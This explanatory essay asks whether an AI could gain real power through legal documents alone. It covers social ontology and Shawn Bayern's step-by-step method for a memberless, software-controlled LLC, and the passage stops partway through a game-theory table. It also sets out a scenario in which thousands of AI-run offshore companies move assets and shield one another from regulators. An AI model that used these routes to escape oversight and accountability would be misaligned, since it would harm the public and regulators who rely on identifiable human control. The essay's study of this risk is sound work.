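# Could an AI gain real power through legal documents and institutions alone?

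## How a document can create power

Much of people's power depends on a status that others recognise. An owner can sell a building, a director can commit a company to a loan and a minister can close a border, and none of them needs to be stronger than the people who comply. That status often begins with a signature or an entry in a register. AI systems can now draft documents, fill in forms and send payment instructions, so it is reasonable to ask whether one could gain real power in the same way, without using physical force.

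People disagree about whether an AI could gain real power through legal documents and institutions alone. Some think company law already has a gap that would allow it. Others think power on paper always stays with the humans behind it, or worry less about the AI's own legal standing than about people who keep signing whatever it gives them. Some lawyers would give AI systems a legal form in order to keep them in check. These disagreements are hard to follow without some idea of what a status is and how a document can create one.

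### Facts that depend on people

The best-known account comes from the American philosopher John Searle, whose *Social Ontology* (2006) begins by distinguishing facts that could have existed without any conscious creatures from facts that could not. The gravitational pull between the earth and the moon is of the first kind, a brute fact. That a certain piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill is of the second kind, because a complete physical and chemical description of the paper would not show that it is money. Facts about money, property, citizenship and public office are institutional facts, which hold only because people collectively treat them as holding.

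They are still matters of fact. A man who believes he still owns the house he sold last year is wrong, and anyone can check that he sold it.

Searle explains institutional facts with three ingredients. First, people can act and think as a "we", as a violinist does when playing one part of an orchestra's symphony. Second, they can give things functions, as when a group uses a log as a bench. The third and decisive ingredient is that they can give a thing a function that its physical make-up could never perform. In Searle's example, a community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps outsiders away because it is hard to climb. Over the years it decays into a line of stones that a child could step across. If everyone goes on treating the line as a boundary, it still keeps outsiders away, but only because they treat it as one. The line now has a status function, a role that a person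 or thing can perform only because others recognise its status.

The remaining ingredient is a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is the thing people start from (this paper, this man, these words), Y is the status, and C is the setting in which the rule applies. Searle calls such rules constitutive because they make an activity possible. Nobody could play chess without the rules of chess, whereas people could drive without traffic rules.

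The formula can support a civilisation, though Searle admits it looks too simple for that, because each status it creates can be the starting point for another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and the promise counts as entering a contract. A status can also involve several institutions at once, as a salary involves an employer, a bank, a currency and a tax authority. Many other statuses can therefore depend on a single form.

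Everything in this picture depends on collective acceptance, which doesn't require approval. A tenant may think that their landlord is a crook and that private landlords are a disgrace, but paying rent to that landlord rather than to the man next door is enough to count as acceptance. Acceptance doesn't take much thought either, since on Searle's view, as Gouvea notes in *Departing from Searle in the Metaphysics of Institutions*, people can contribute to recognising a rule without being conscious of doing so.

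Critics have challenged the role of acceptance in this theory. Han, in *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, argues that Searle generalised from democracies and that collective acceptance does not explain dictatorships. Flynn, in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, takes up a related objection, that a theory based on acceptance cannot make sense of dissenters. Searle partly answers these objections in a lecture, *Human Social Reality and Language*, where he observes that totalitarian leaders look all-powerful from outside but are desperately insecure from inside, because their position also depends on people continuing to go along. This stretches the word "acceptance" a long way, since people who obey for fear of being shot accept a regime in roughly the way a hostage accepts a gunman. The word fits leases and bank accounts much better, because most people go along with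 them out of habit. A theory that dropped the word and treated institutions as stable patterns of mutually expected behaviour would describe the same conduct.

### Declarations, rights and legal powers

Searle explains how a status begins by drawing on his earlier work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking. A statement is supposed to fit the world, while an order or a promise is supposed to get the world to fit the words. A declaration does both at once, because it makes something true by representing it as true. The chair adjourns a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned". The words "this note is legal tender for all debts public and private" on American banknotes are also a declaration. In the lecture Searle makes the strong claim that all institutional reality begins with representations of this form and lasts only while people keep repeating them. These representations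 need not be explicit. If colleagues never decide anything until Sally arrives, she has become the boss without anyone announcing it.

People go to this trouble because statuses give power. Searle calls this deontic power, meaning the rights, duties, permissions and authorisations attached to a status. Searle writes the basic form as "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where S is a person and A an action, and treats an obligation as a negative power. The president of the United States, for example, may command the armed forces and must deliver a State of the Union address. Such powers work by giving other people reasons to act that do not depend on what those people want. A debtor who would rather keep the money still has a reason to pay. According to Searle, a status gives no real power without other people's recognition.

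"Right" covers several different things in ordinary speech, so lawyers need more precise terms. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld separated these meanings in the scheme of opposites and correlatives printed in *Hohfeld on Rights*. In the strict sense, a right is a claim that someone else act or refrain from acting, and its correlative is that person's duty. A legal power is the ability to change legal relations by one's own choice. Its correlative is a liability, which for Hohfeld means being exposed to such a change.

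A landowner has a right that strangers keep off the land and a separate power to sell it. An agent with authority to sell may have that power without any right to the land. An owner who has promised a neighbour never to sell to a certain buyer can still make a valid sale to that buyer, though doing so breaches the promise. Hohfeld gives a rough monetary value for one legal power. Someone offers by letter to sell land worth fifteen thousand dollars for ten thousand. Until the offer lapses or the seller withdraws it, the recipient can bind the seller by posting an acceptance, and that power is worth about five thousand dollars.

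For an AI, legal powers matter more than rights because anyone who can sell, appoint and dismiss, even on someone else's behalf, can change who owns what and who works for whom. Someone with only rights mostly has to wait for others to perform their duties.

Rights and powers usually belong to persons, and lawyers use that word in two senses. A natural person is a human being. A juristic person is an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI system is not a natural person, which is why much of the argument is about companies, particularly AI-run companies. In an AI-run company, an AI system makes the business decisions, whoever owns the company.

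### A company with nothing underneath

Companies were a problem for Searle because he had insisted, in his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, that every institutional fact rests on something physical, even if it is only "a blip on a computer disk". The philosopher Barry Smith attacked this claim in an exchange with Searle, published in 2003 under the same title. Smith argued that the blip isn't money, since nobody can buy anything with it. It represents the money in the account, just as an IOU records a debt without being the debt, and a debt can exist with no paper at all.

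Smith's oddest case is a Dutch painting that a family's representatives acquire in Amsterdam. No document of the deal survives, but almost a century later a long investigation finds no competing claim and confirms the family's title. If the family owns the painting now, it also owned it through all the decades when there was no document to bear the status of ownership. In such cases, the status (Y) exists without an X that bears it.

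Searle replied that the formula was a mnemonic, never a definition, and that Smith had looked for social *objects* when the subject was social *facts*. He also pointed out that a status can outlive whatever created it. A promise made on Tuesday still binds on Friday, after the sound has gone, and a company, once created, "need have no physical realization". He conceded the point about computer records, accepting that magnetic traces represent money but are not money themselves.

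By 2006 Searle had adopted Smith's term, "free-standing Y terms", for statuses that are not attached to a physical object. A company needs a mailing address and a list of officers, but no physical thing is the company. The deontic powers belong directly to the people in the relevant positions. Searle compares this to blindfold chess, in which a player has a queen without having a piece of wood, because having a queen means being able to make certain moves.

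Hindriks, in *The Social Ontology of Money*, finds it somewhat mysterious how a status that people impose on nothing could have any effect in the world. Hindriks concludes that money, at least in some cases, is not an object. It may instead be a property that agents have, and having it is a form of social power.

The dispute answers one objection to an AI holding power, which is that software has no body with which to own or hold anything. Companies have no bodies either, and they own assets and owe debts on an enormous scale. Searle's later position, which Smith quotes, raises a harder objection, that free-standing statuses "always bottom out in actual human beings who have the powers". If this is true of all institutions, an AI cannot be the final holder of those powers, but it settles much less if it only describes the institutions people have built so far.

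### Why the record matters so much

If a company is not a physical thing, something else must keep it in existence after its founders have stopped talking. Smith (2014) argues in *Document Acts* that documents do this. He defines a document act as something "humans (or other agents)" do with a document as a document, such as signing, stamping, filing or registering it, or using it to grant permission. Burning old manuscripts to keep warm doesn't count. A contract creates an obligation, a statute of incorporation creates a corporation, a title deed creates a property right, and a licence creates a permission. Documents can also end things, as when a divorce decree ends a marriage or a notice of dismissal ends a job.

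Speech leaves no lasting record. That does little harm in a village, where everyone remembers who promised what, but strangers who deal with each other across distance and over decades need records they can inspect, copy, amend and attach to other documents. Smith thinks that large-scale commerce developed alongside such records. He cites the historian Michael Clanchy's finding that by 1300 hundreds of thousands of peasants' charters gave English smallholders title to their land. Smith draws on the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, whose thesis, as Smith puts it in *How to Do Things with Documents* (2012), is that many of the entities that structure modern life exist because paper or digital documents support them.

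De Soto's evidence also shows how much power people can lack without a document. Searle discusses his example of Egypt, where a vast amount of private property has no deed. Neighbours recognise the occupiers as owners, so on Searle's account the occupiers have that status and some power from it. But banks will not lend against their houses without official proof of ownership. Local recognition works only among people who know the owner. The register extends it to strangers, who check the record and seldom ask about the person behind it.

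Smith applies the conditions for speech acts to document acts, which can fail unless whoever fills in the document has the authority to do so, has appropriate intentions, and does it in the right setting. Documents also add roles such as witness, notary and registrar, and each role adds another way for the act to fail. The phrase "or other agents" in Smith's definition leaves room for a signatory that is not human, but the condition about intentions may exclude one. Smith does not resolve this, although his closing pages describe a phone that sends an order to a vending machine, after which several companies' computers produce the records automatically.

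### One small company, from filing to eviction

A person's recorded status can also differ from their actual status. In his exchange with Searle, Smith imagines a killer who buries a homeowner under concrete in her cellar and doctors the registration documents, so that everyone takes him for the owner. Smith says the killer counts as the owner but is not the owner. Searle answers that anyone who says he "is not" the owner is appealing to other criteria, which people accept as overriding the mistaken practice. Either way, the killer can collect rent on the house for as long as the deception lasts.

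If real power is the ability to get others to act and to control resources, the killer has it, even though he lacks the title. Having this ability is different from holding a status. For example, a government in exile may have all the titles and be unable to get a road repaired.

Setting up a company shows how a document normally leads to power. Suppose a founder sets one up to run a bakery. The details vary by country, but the main steps look much the same.

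| Step | Who declares | What record results | Which human must act physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder files a certificate | The founder, by signing it | The filed document | The founder, if only by typing and clicking |
| The company comes into existence | The registrar, by accepting the filing | An entry in the companies register | A clerk, or nobody where software handles the filing |
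| The company opens an account | The bank, on a director's application | An account number and a balance in the bank's ledger | Someone who proves their identity to the bank |
| The company leases a shop | The landlord, and a director for the company | A signed lease | Whoever hands over the keys |
| The company hires bakers | A manager for the company, and each baker | Employment contracts and payroll entries | The bakers, who get up at four and bake |
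| The company has a trespasser removed | A court, or an officer who accepts the company's claim | A court order or a police report | The officers who walk the man out |

This is an everyday example of Searle's stack. The filing counts as the creation of a company, the company counts as a customer of the bank and then as a tenant, and the tenancy entitles it to have the trespasser removed. Most of the steps are also exercises of legal power in Hohfeld's sense. For example, a director who signs the lease makes the company a tenant and gives the landlord a claim to rent.

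The physical work grows from a few keystrokes at the start to two officers removing a man who does not want to leave. Nearly all of it is done by people who have no say in the company's plans and little interest in who makes them. The bakers work because they have contracts and expect wages, and the officers go by the lease or the court order. Nobody in the last three rows needs to know who thought of opening a bakery, and they would act much the same if the idea had come from a machine.

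Some steps involve more scrutiny than others. Searle distinguishes declarations that only create a state of affairs, such as a declaration of war, from those that follow a finding of fact, such as a guilty verdict. A registrar who checks only that a form is complete comes close to making the first kind. A bank that verifies a customer's identity, or a court that hears both sides, has to establish facts first, so those are the steps where someone might notice that no human is running the bakery.

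### What "purely through paperwork" could mean

Whether an AI could gain control of such a bakery purely through paperwork depends on what "purely" excludes, and people who argue about this often exclude different things.

It could mean that no human approves anything (the no-approval reading). The AI files the certificate, the registry's software accepts it, and the company then gets its account, lease and contracts without a human signing on its behalf.

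On a weaker reading, people still sign the documents but don't make the decisions behind them. A director signs the lease and a manager signs the contracts, but the AI chose the shop, set the wages and drafted every page, and the people barely read what they sign.

The most demanding version, in which nobody anywhere uses force, fails, as the last row of the table shows. The trespasser reads the lease and stays where he is. Unless someone might come and remove him, the company's right to the shop has no effect on him. Searle carefully separates institutional power from brute force, but he concedes in the same lecture that "just about all known political systems require military and police force" to back it. In his reply to Smith, he says that judges and lawyers, and in the end perhaps armies, settle rival claims to property.

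A title gives its holder little control of a shop if it works only until someone refuses to comply. It has to be enforceable against people who are unwilling, and some tenants who pay on time do so because they know what happens to those who don't. Still, most leases run their course without police involvement, and Searle thinks that statuses work best when people take them so much for granted that they hardly notice them.

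An AI could hold power without any force of its own, provided that the officers, the bank and the bakers accept its documents as valid. A ninety-year-old landlord does not carry out evictions in person, and neither does a pension fund. Both rely on officers who act because the landlord or the fund holds legal title to the property. If relying on other people's force disqualified an AI from holding power, it would disqualify almost every human owner too.

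The other two readings remain open, and they call for different evidence. The law determines whether an AI could do without human approval, because it sets which acts need a human signature and whether a machine's act can bind anyone. Whether approval could become an empty formality depends more on the people who sign and how closely they read.

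## The case that company law already gives AI a route

People who think an AI could do without human approval usually start from the American limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts, and they can run it largely as they like under a private contract, the operating agreement. American law requires a corporation's managers to be human, according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, but in other kinds of firm the manager can be another company.

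Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested that an LLC might have no owners and be controlled by software. The idea appeared in Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), an essay about digital money. A bank's trading program moves large sums, but the accounts are in the name of the bank or its clients. A program that holds the keys to some bitcoins can spend them without a bank account, so it avoids the identity check that required a human in the bakery example. But money alone would not let the program own a building or sue a customer who failed to pay. It would need a legal entity for that, and Bayern proposed an LLC with no members.

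### How to leave a company to a program

The method has four steps, which Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out as follows:

1. A human founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment the program runs on, along with any intellectual property in it.
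4. The founder gives up membership, and nobody takes the founder's place.

The argument relies mainly on the company's operating agreement. Contracts often tie people's duties to something that isn't a party to the contract, such as a published rate that sets the interest on a loan. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, extends this to software, arguing that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm that people can discern. Under such an agreement, if the program outputs "buy", the company has agreed to buy. This is a form of attribution, in which the law treats the act of one person or machine as the act of another. A court would need to establish what the output was, but not whether the program understood it.

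Once the equipment is transferred, the company also owns the machine that its controlling program runs on, so no outsider can switch the program off simply by owning the hardware.

Bayern claims only a thin kind of legal personhood for the result, meaning that it can have the rights, duties and powers in Hohfeld's scheme. The company could buy land, hire staff, sue and be sued. Strictly, those powers belong to the company, not the program, but Bayern thinks the program has a very close substitute for personhood because no member is left to overrule it.

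None of this requires much intelligence. Bayern's examples of suitable software include a broker of cloud computing and an automated escrow agent, which holds money until both sides of a deal have performed. Lawsuits are the one thing such a company could not ignore, because a court can rule against a defendant who never answers. The founder could arrange in advance for a lawyer on retainer to handle them. The method therefore nearly fits the no-approval reading. It needs a human founder at the start and perhaps a lawyer on call, but nobody has to approve the company's decisions after the founder leaves.

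### The ninety-day rule

Lawyers largely accept the first three steps, though one could object that an agreement to follow a program is too vague to enforce. The fourth step is the problem because, under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have based their laws on, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member.

Bayern answers that the ninety-day rule applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. The model statute lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and it is not on the list. A founder could therefore remove the time limit before leaving. Courts and state officials would keep their powers to dissolve the company, whatever the agreement said.

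Dissolution would not end the company immediately either. It can still sue and sell assets while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years, and that person need not be a member. In *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, Burri describes working with Bayern and four other lawyers to adapt the method to American, German, Swiss and British law. Burri admits that most of the techniques rely on rules meant for temporary phases in a company's life, and asks whether an entrepreneur should be free to prolong a winding-up merely to keep an AI's legal personality going.

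Matthew Scherer attacked the whole scheme in a series of online essays and a 2019 law review article. According to Bayern, Scherer starts with New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and concludes that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Scherer also points to the human pronouns that the statute uses for managers. Scherer's broader objection is that law exists to order human affairs and that a court would find a company with nobody in it absurd.

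Bayern has the stronger argument on the wording. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for companies that survive a period without members. The pronouns are weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Virginia even allows an LLC to be formed with no members, and sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves. Lawyers use such provisions to create "shelf" companies, which they keep ready for future clients.

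Bayern's use of these provisions fits less easily with their purpose. A shelf company is meant to have an owner eventually, so a legislature that allows it to exist without one in the meantime has not obviously approved of a company that will never have one. Bayern concedes that the two are different, and cites statutes and legal trends but no decision about a permanently ownerless company. The fourth step therefore depends on a plausible reading of existing law, while the first three are already established by it.

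Bayern also doubts that a court would face the question in the abstract. Suppose a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. If the court declares the company dissolved, should the seller get the house back and also keep the money? And what wrong have the neighbours suffered that would entitle them to sue? These problems give a judge good reason to leave past deals alone, but less reason to let the company keep making new ones.

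### Members who cannot interfere

If a court insisted on members, the founder could supply some by forming two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. Each LLC would then have the other as its only member, and each would still follow its program. American corporation law stops shares held in a circle like this from voting, but the typical LLC statute has no such rule.

Another way is to recruit members who can never muster enough votes to change anything. Bayern imagines a thousand strangers, each of whom accepts a small fee to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision, and twenty take a further payment to vote against everything. At most 980 can then vote in favour, so the program's instructions stand. In a post on an Oxford University law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether such a company differs from one with no members. The two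 hardly differ in everyday business, but here any member could ask a court to dissolve the company because it is deadlocked. Judges seldom agree to do so.

Bayern contrasts both devices with the simplest arrangement, in which the founder stays on as the only member. That founder could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money, so the program would run the company only as long as the founder allowed it.

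Outsiders would find any of this hard to detect, because operating agreements are private and the model statute requires founders to file only basic details such as the company's name and address. A founder could also lie and name a member who does not exist. This last possibility assumes that officials would fail to catch the lie, and it has little to do with whether the law offers a route, since people can file false papers under any law.

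A company organised in one state can usually do business in the others, whose courts apply its home state's law to its internal affairs. Bayern argues that if even one state accepted memberless companies, founders could register there and operate across the country. He said in Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that such structures already work and that regulators would find them very hard to prevent. But Burri thinks it is unclear how far other countries will tolerate novel uses of a foreign business form.

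The American law professor Lynn LoPucki agreed with Bayern that the gap exists but considered it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. LoPucki did not expect the states to close the gap, because they compete for company registrations. A state that barred AI control would risk losing business, and the ban would achieve little because the companies could register in another state.

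This is a forecast about legislators, and there is some evidence on both sides. At least four states explicitly prohibit AI personhood (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026, *The Rights Monster*), so legislatures are willing to act. But those bans may not cover an LLC controlled by software, because it is still an ordinary company. Competition among the states would not prevent Congress from setting a national rule, and Bayern himself accepts that legislators could repeal the relevant statutes.

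### An all-purpose key

Bayern had found a use for company law that its drafters probably never considered. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in the *Financial Times* that "non-human corporations" be openly recognised as a new legal category. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper with a column titled, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents".

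Harari argues that personhood would be an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems. In the version of the column that Ratopati published as *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari writes that an AI-run company could own property, hire workers, trade internationally, sue people and donate to political campaigns. Companies already do all of this, but Harari's point is that AI-run ones could do it without any human helping or taking responsibility. Harari had said at the World Economic Forum in January that governments might one day give AI legal personhood, but had not expected that day to come within months.

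Company status works like a key to other kinds of status. Courts and customs offices deal with companies as a class, so a government that grants company status grants a place in many institutions at once. But the key is not all-purpose, because several of those institutions, including banks, make their own checks, and a certificate of registration would not be enough for an AI to pass all of them.

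Milei answered Harari twice, briefly on the day the column appeared and later at length. He argued that recognition would make AI-run firms easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. Harari is best known for *Sapiens*, a history of humanity in which shared fictions, including companies, allow large numbers of strangers to cooperate. According to *A Company That Was Nobody*, by the blogger smtx, Milei quoted the book back to Harari to argue that humans have always used fictions to organise collective work.

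This is historically accurate, but it does not answer Harari's worry. The fictions in *Sapiens* coordinate people, and someone inside the institution can usually refuse an order or resign over it. Harari is objecting to a company with no person at the decision-making level who could refuse or resign.

Milei had also praised the corporate capitalism that began with the Dutch East India Company. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) grants that this capitalism brought enormous growth, but adds that the company waged wars and slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand that they trade only with it. The company's soldiers did the killing, so the example shows what a chartered company can do through the people it pays, and it supports Harari at least as much as Milei.

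### The rights a company already has

In *The Rights Monster*, Erik Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, make the fullest recent case that companies are a shortcut to power for AI. Much of the paper argues that current AI systems do not deserve the inalienable rights of natural persons, but part of it concerns juristic persons, such as companies. Over several centuries companies have accumulated many of the rights that people have, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too", so legislators would not have to grant the AI anything.

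"Inherits" is a little imprecise, since the rights stay with the company and end when it does. But an AI that decides when the company sues, what it buys and which causes it funds has most of the practical benefit of those rights.

For Hoel, political spending is the clearest example. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the United States Supreme Court held that the government cannot limit what companies spend on their own election advertising. Companies can also give to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. *Human Indignity* (2018) had already warned that the ruling lets an AI-controlled corporation turn wealth into political power. Such a company could pay its workers less than they need to live on, lobby over minimum wages and pensions, and oppose any redistribution of wealth. It could also use human figureheads to campaign for greater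 rights for AIs or for companies.

*Human Indignity* overstates the ruling by describing it as permitting unrestricted donations to politicians. Federal law still forbids companies to give money directly to candidates for federal office. It also forbids foreign companies to spend money on American elections, so an AI-run company would need to register in the United States to do so lawfully. Within those limits, the law already lets companies spend money on elections, and nobody would have to reinterpret a statute to include an AI-run company. It is less clear how much power this would bring, because campaign money pays for advertisements and attention, but people still cast the votes.

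Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slippery slope towards more, partly because people find it far easier to see a person in an AI than in a company, and partly because an AI can argue for its own rights. This is a prediction about public opinion and has little to do with company law.

### Thousands of sister companies

Software, unlike a person, can be copied. Hoel warns that an AI with the vote could outnumber the human electorate by cloning itself. Companies do not vote in national elections, so the effect of multiplying them depends on the right in question. Splitting a million dollars among a thousand companies does not increase the total they can spend. But each company can bring its own lawsuits and defend its own case, and its debts are normally its own, so a group gains more of these protections each time it registers another company.

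Hoel and Aguirre build their main scenario on this route, and Markovic (2026) describes it in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. In the scenario, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits decentralised autonomous organisations, bodies that run largely on rules written in software. The companies do business in the United States or the European Union, and when a regulator pursues one, the others come to its aid.

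| Stage of the scenario | Existing law | Assumption about regulators | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of companies register offshore | The Marshall Islands permits decentralised autonomous organisations | The registry accepts them in bulk | Fill in forms |
| They trade in the US or EU | Foreign companies can often do business there | Officials tolerate an unfamiliar kind of company | Run a business well enough to have something to lose |
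| The group files many court challenges at once | Companies can sue | Courts hear the cases separately | Prepare and coordinate the cases |
| Assets move to sister companies | Companies can transfer property | Nobody freezes the assets in time | Act faster than the authorities |
| New companies replace the old | Founders can register more than one company | The registry goes on accepting them | Keep track of the whole group |

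Existing law provides only part of what each stage of the route requires. Human fraudsters already hide behind chains of shell companies. An AI would make these chains cheaper and less risky to manage, since a person who runs a thousand shell companies needs helpers who expect payment and may talk to the police.

Punishment would also deter these companies less. Hoel and Aguirre point out that an AI-run company that breaks the law faces at worst a fine or dissolution, because there is no person to imprison. Suppose breaking a rule would earn ten million dollars and carry a one-in-five chance of a thirty-million-dollar fine. The expected fine is six million, so a company run only for profit would break the rule. A human director would also have to consider the risk of prison. Doubling the fine would raise the expected fine to twelve million and make breaking the rule unprofitable, but only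 if the company had sixty million dollars to lose. If it holds two million and its sister companies hold the rest, the regulator may be able to collect only two million.

"Nobody to imprison" describes the company better than the people around it, since a founder who sets up an AI-run company to commit fraud can still go to prison. Markovic notes that since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The gap in accountability is widest when investigators cannot trace the founder, or when the founder meant no harm and the program later found a profitable way to cause it.

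Prosecutors would have trouble proving a case against the company itself. Corporate guilt depends on what employees intended, and in an AI-run company the evidence of intent would be in the AI's reasoning logs, which could run to billions of documents. Prosecutors could search the logs with software, though, and they would have a record of private reasoning that they never get from a human director. Reasoning that people cannot read would be a greater obstacle than the number of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to follow.

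Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human who controls it and answers for it, but they admit they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) expresses less concern about AI-run companies, arguing that the state's power to dissolve a corporation is already an off-switch. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, regulators can still shut down any company they reach, but only one at a time, while the group keeps registering new ones.

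## The case that paper power stays in human hands

Sceptics can accept everything Bayern says about LLC statutes and still deny that a program would gain any power from them. They have two arguments. The first is that a document changes the world only if somebody means something by it, and machines have no minds and so mean nothing. If this is right, it applies to any program, however capable. The second is that a title gives its holder power only while officials, banks and trading partners act on it, and humans can stop doing so. This would apply even to a machine that had a mind.

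### Signing without meaning it

In the Chinese room thought experiment, from *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which ones to pass out when certain others come in. The people outside treat the symbols as questions and answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand a word. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding or for intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought or a sentence is about something.

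Some critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese symbol meant "hamburger".

If Searle is right, an AI that fills in a company's certificate is like the man in his Chinese room. It produces the correct marks without intending to form a company, so it fails Smith's condition that whoever completes a document must have appropriate intentions.

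Smith denies that machines could ever meet that condition, even though his definition of document acts left room for "other agents". He and Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness because nobody can model these things mathematically. In APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022), they give the same reason for telling readers to "Relax" about the fear that AI could become an immortal dictator.

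Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the argument on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, but the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If players start with $100, after twenty rounds their average wealth is about $265, while the typical player has $35.

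Machine learning depends on new cases resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and the human world never stay similar enough for that, so a machine will always fail in some new situation where a person would cope. The gamble doesn't prove this, since a line of algebra gives the typical player's losses, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are different. They also attack the evidence that AI is becoming generally capable. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. But some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which would make a model look worse than it was. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not prove general intelligence impossible, and that models keep improving on tests designed to keep the answers out of their training data.

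Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about general intelligence, their argument applies least to paperwork. A form leaves out nearly everything unpredictable about a situation, and they accept that machines can model regular patterns. Landgrebe's company has supplied systems for insurance claims, property management and medical billing since 2013. Getting a business through a strike or a hostile lawsuit is much less regular, so if they are right, an AI might still eventually lose the power it had gained.

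Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts that general AI is impossible but doubts that ruling the world requires it. Fjelland worries that people stop using their own judgement. In 1995 the crew of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* followed a navigation system that had no will of its own. The GPS antenna had come out of position, and the ship drifted off course for about thirty hours. An officer failed to report that an expected buoy had not been seen, and the ship ran onto a sandbar.

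Philosophers also disagree about whether machines lack minds. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the question of whether AI systems have beliefs and other stable intentional states as "largely an empirical matter", and cites research that found consistent representations of space and time inside them. Searle would say that these representations are still only symbols, like those in his Chinese room. The dispute has lasted more than forty years, and registrars are unlikely to wait for it to be settled before they process a form.

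### When the signatory needs no mind

A declaration also takes effect only if the speaker has the authority to make it. A wedding guest who says "I now pronounce you husband and wife" marries nobody, even if the guest means it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports a version of this point by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who consider declarations by language systems inappropriate because the systems lack the authority to make legal or ceremonial changes. Lacking authority is a different problem from lacking a mind, because people can confer authority, just as the wedding guest could apply for a licence. This objection therefore rests on current law, which legislators could change.

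Searle's own theory also weakens the argument about minds. In "X counts as Y in context C", X doesn't need a mind, so a line of stones can count as a boundary. In January 2018 officials in Virginia settled a tied election to the state's House of Delegates by drawing a name from a bowl, and the result gave the Republicans a majority of 51 to 49. The bowl and the slip of paper had no intentions, but the draw decided who took the seat because Virginians already had a rule that a draw would settle a tie.

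An operating agreement of the kind Bayern describes directs a company to act on a program's output. If the law attributes that output to the company, the relevant intentions are those of the founder who signed the agreement. Whether a court would accept that attribution is a legal question that the Chinese room argument does not settle.

A sceptic can reply that the power then belongs to the founder. This is right for a ticket machine, whose owner sets the prices and can unplug it. But a founder may have given up membership, be unable to change the program's instructions and be dead by the time the program buys a warehouse. The reply is much less convincing in that case, because the founder meant the program's choices to count but did not make them.

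Searle drew a broader conclusion in a 2014 book review, writing that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He thought a machine without consciousness could not have real malice, so there was no danger of such machines rising up by themselves. Hibbard (2014) replies in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle had admitted that behaviour is enough for flying a plane or driving a car, and it is hard to see why buying a building should be different. A tenant of an AI-run company has to leave when the lease ends, whether or not the AI is capable of wanting the flat back.

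The argument about minds may show that a human has to set up the arrangement, but it doesn't show that a human has to stay in control of it.

### Two farmers and one field

The argument about enforcement requires no assumptions about minds. In Searle's own account, the power of a status depends on people recognizing it. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) uses game theory to make this dependence on other people more precise. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing course while the others stay the same.

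In their example, two people, here called Anna and Ben, want to use the same piece of land. Each cell below lists Anna's payoff first.

| | Ben uses the land | Ben stays off |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna uses the land** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
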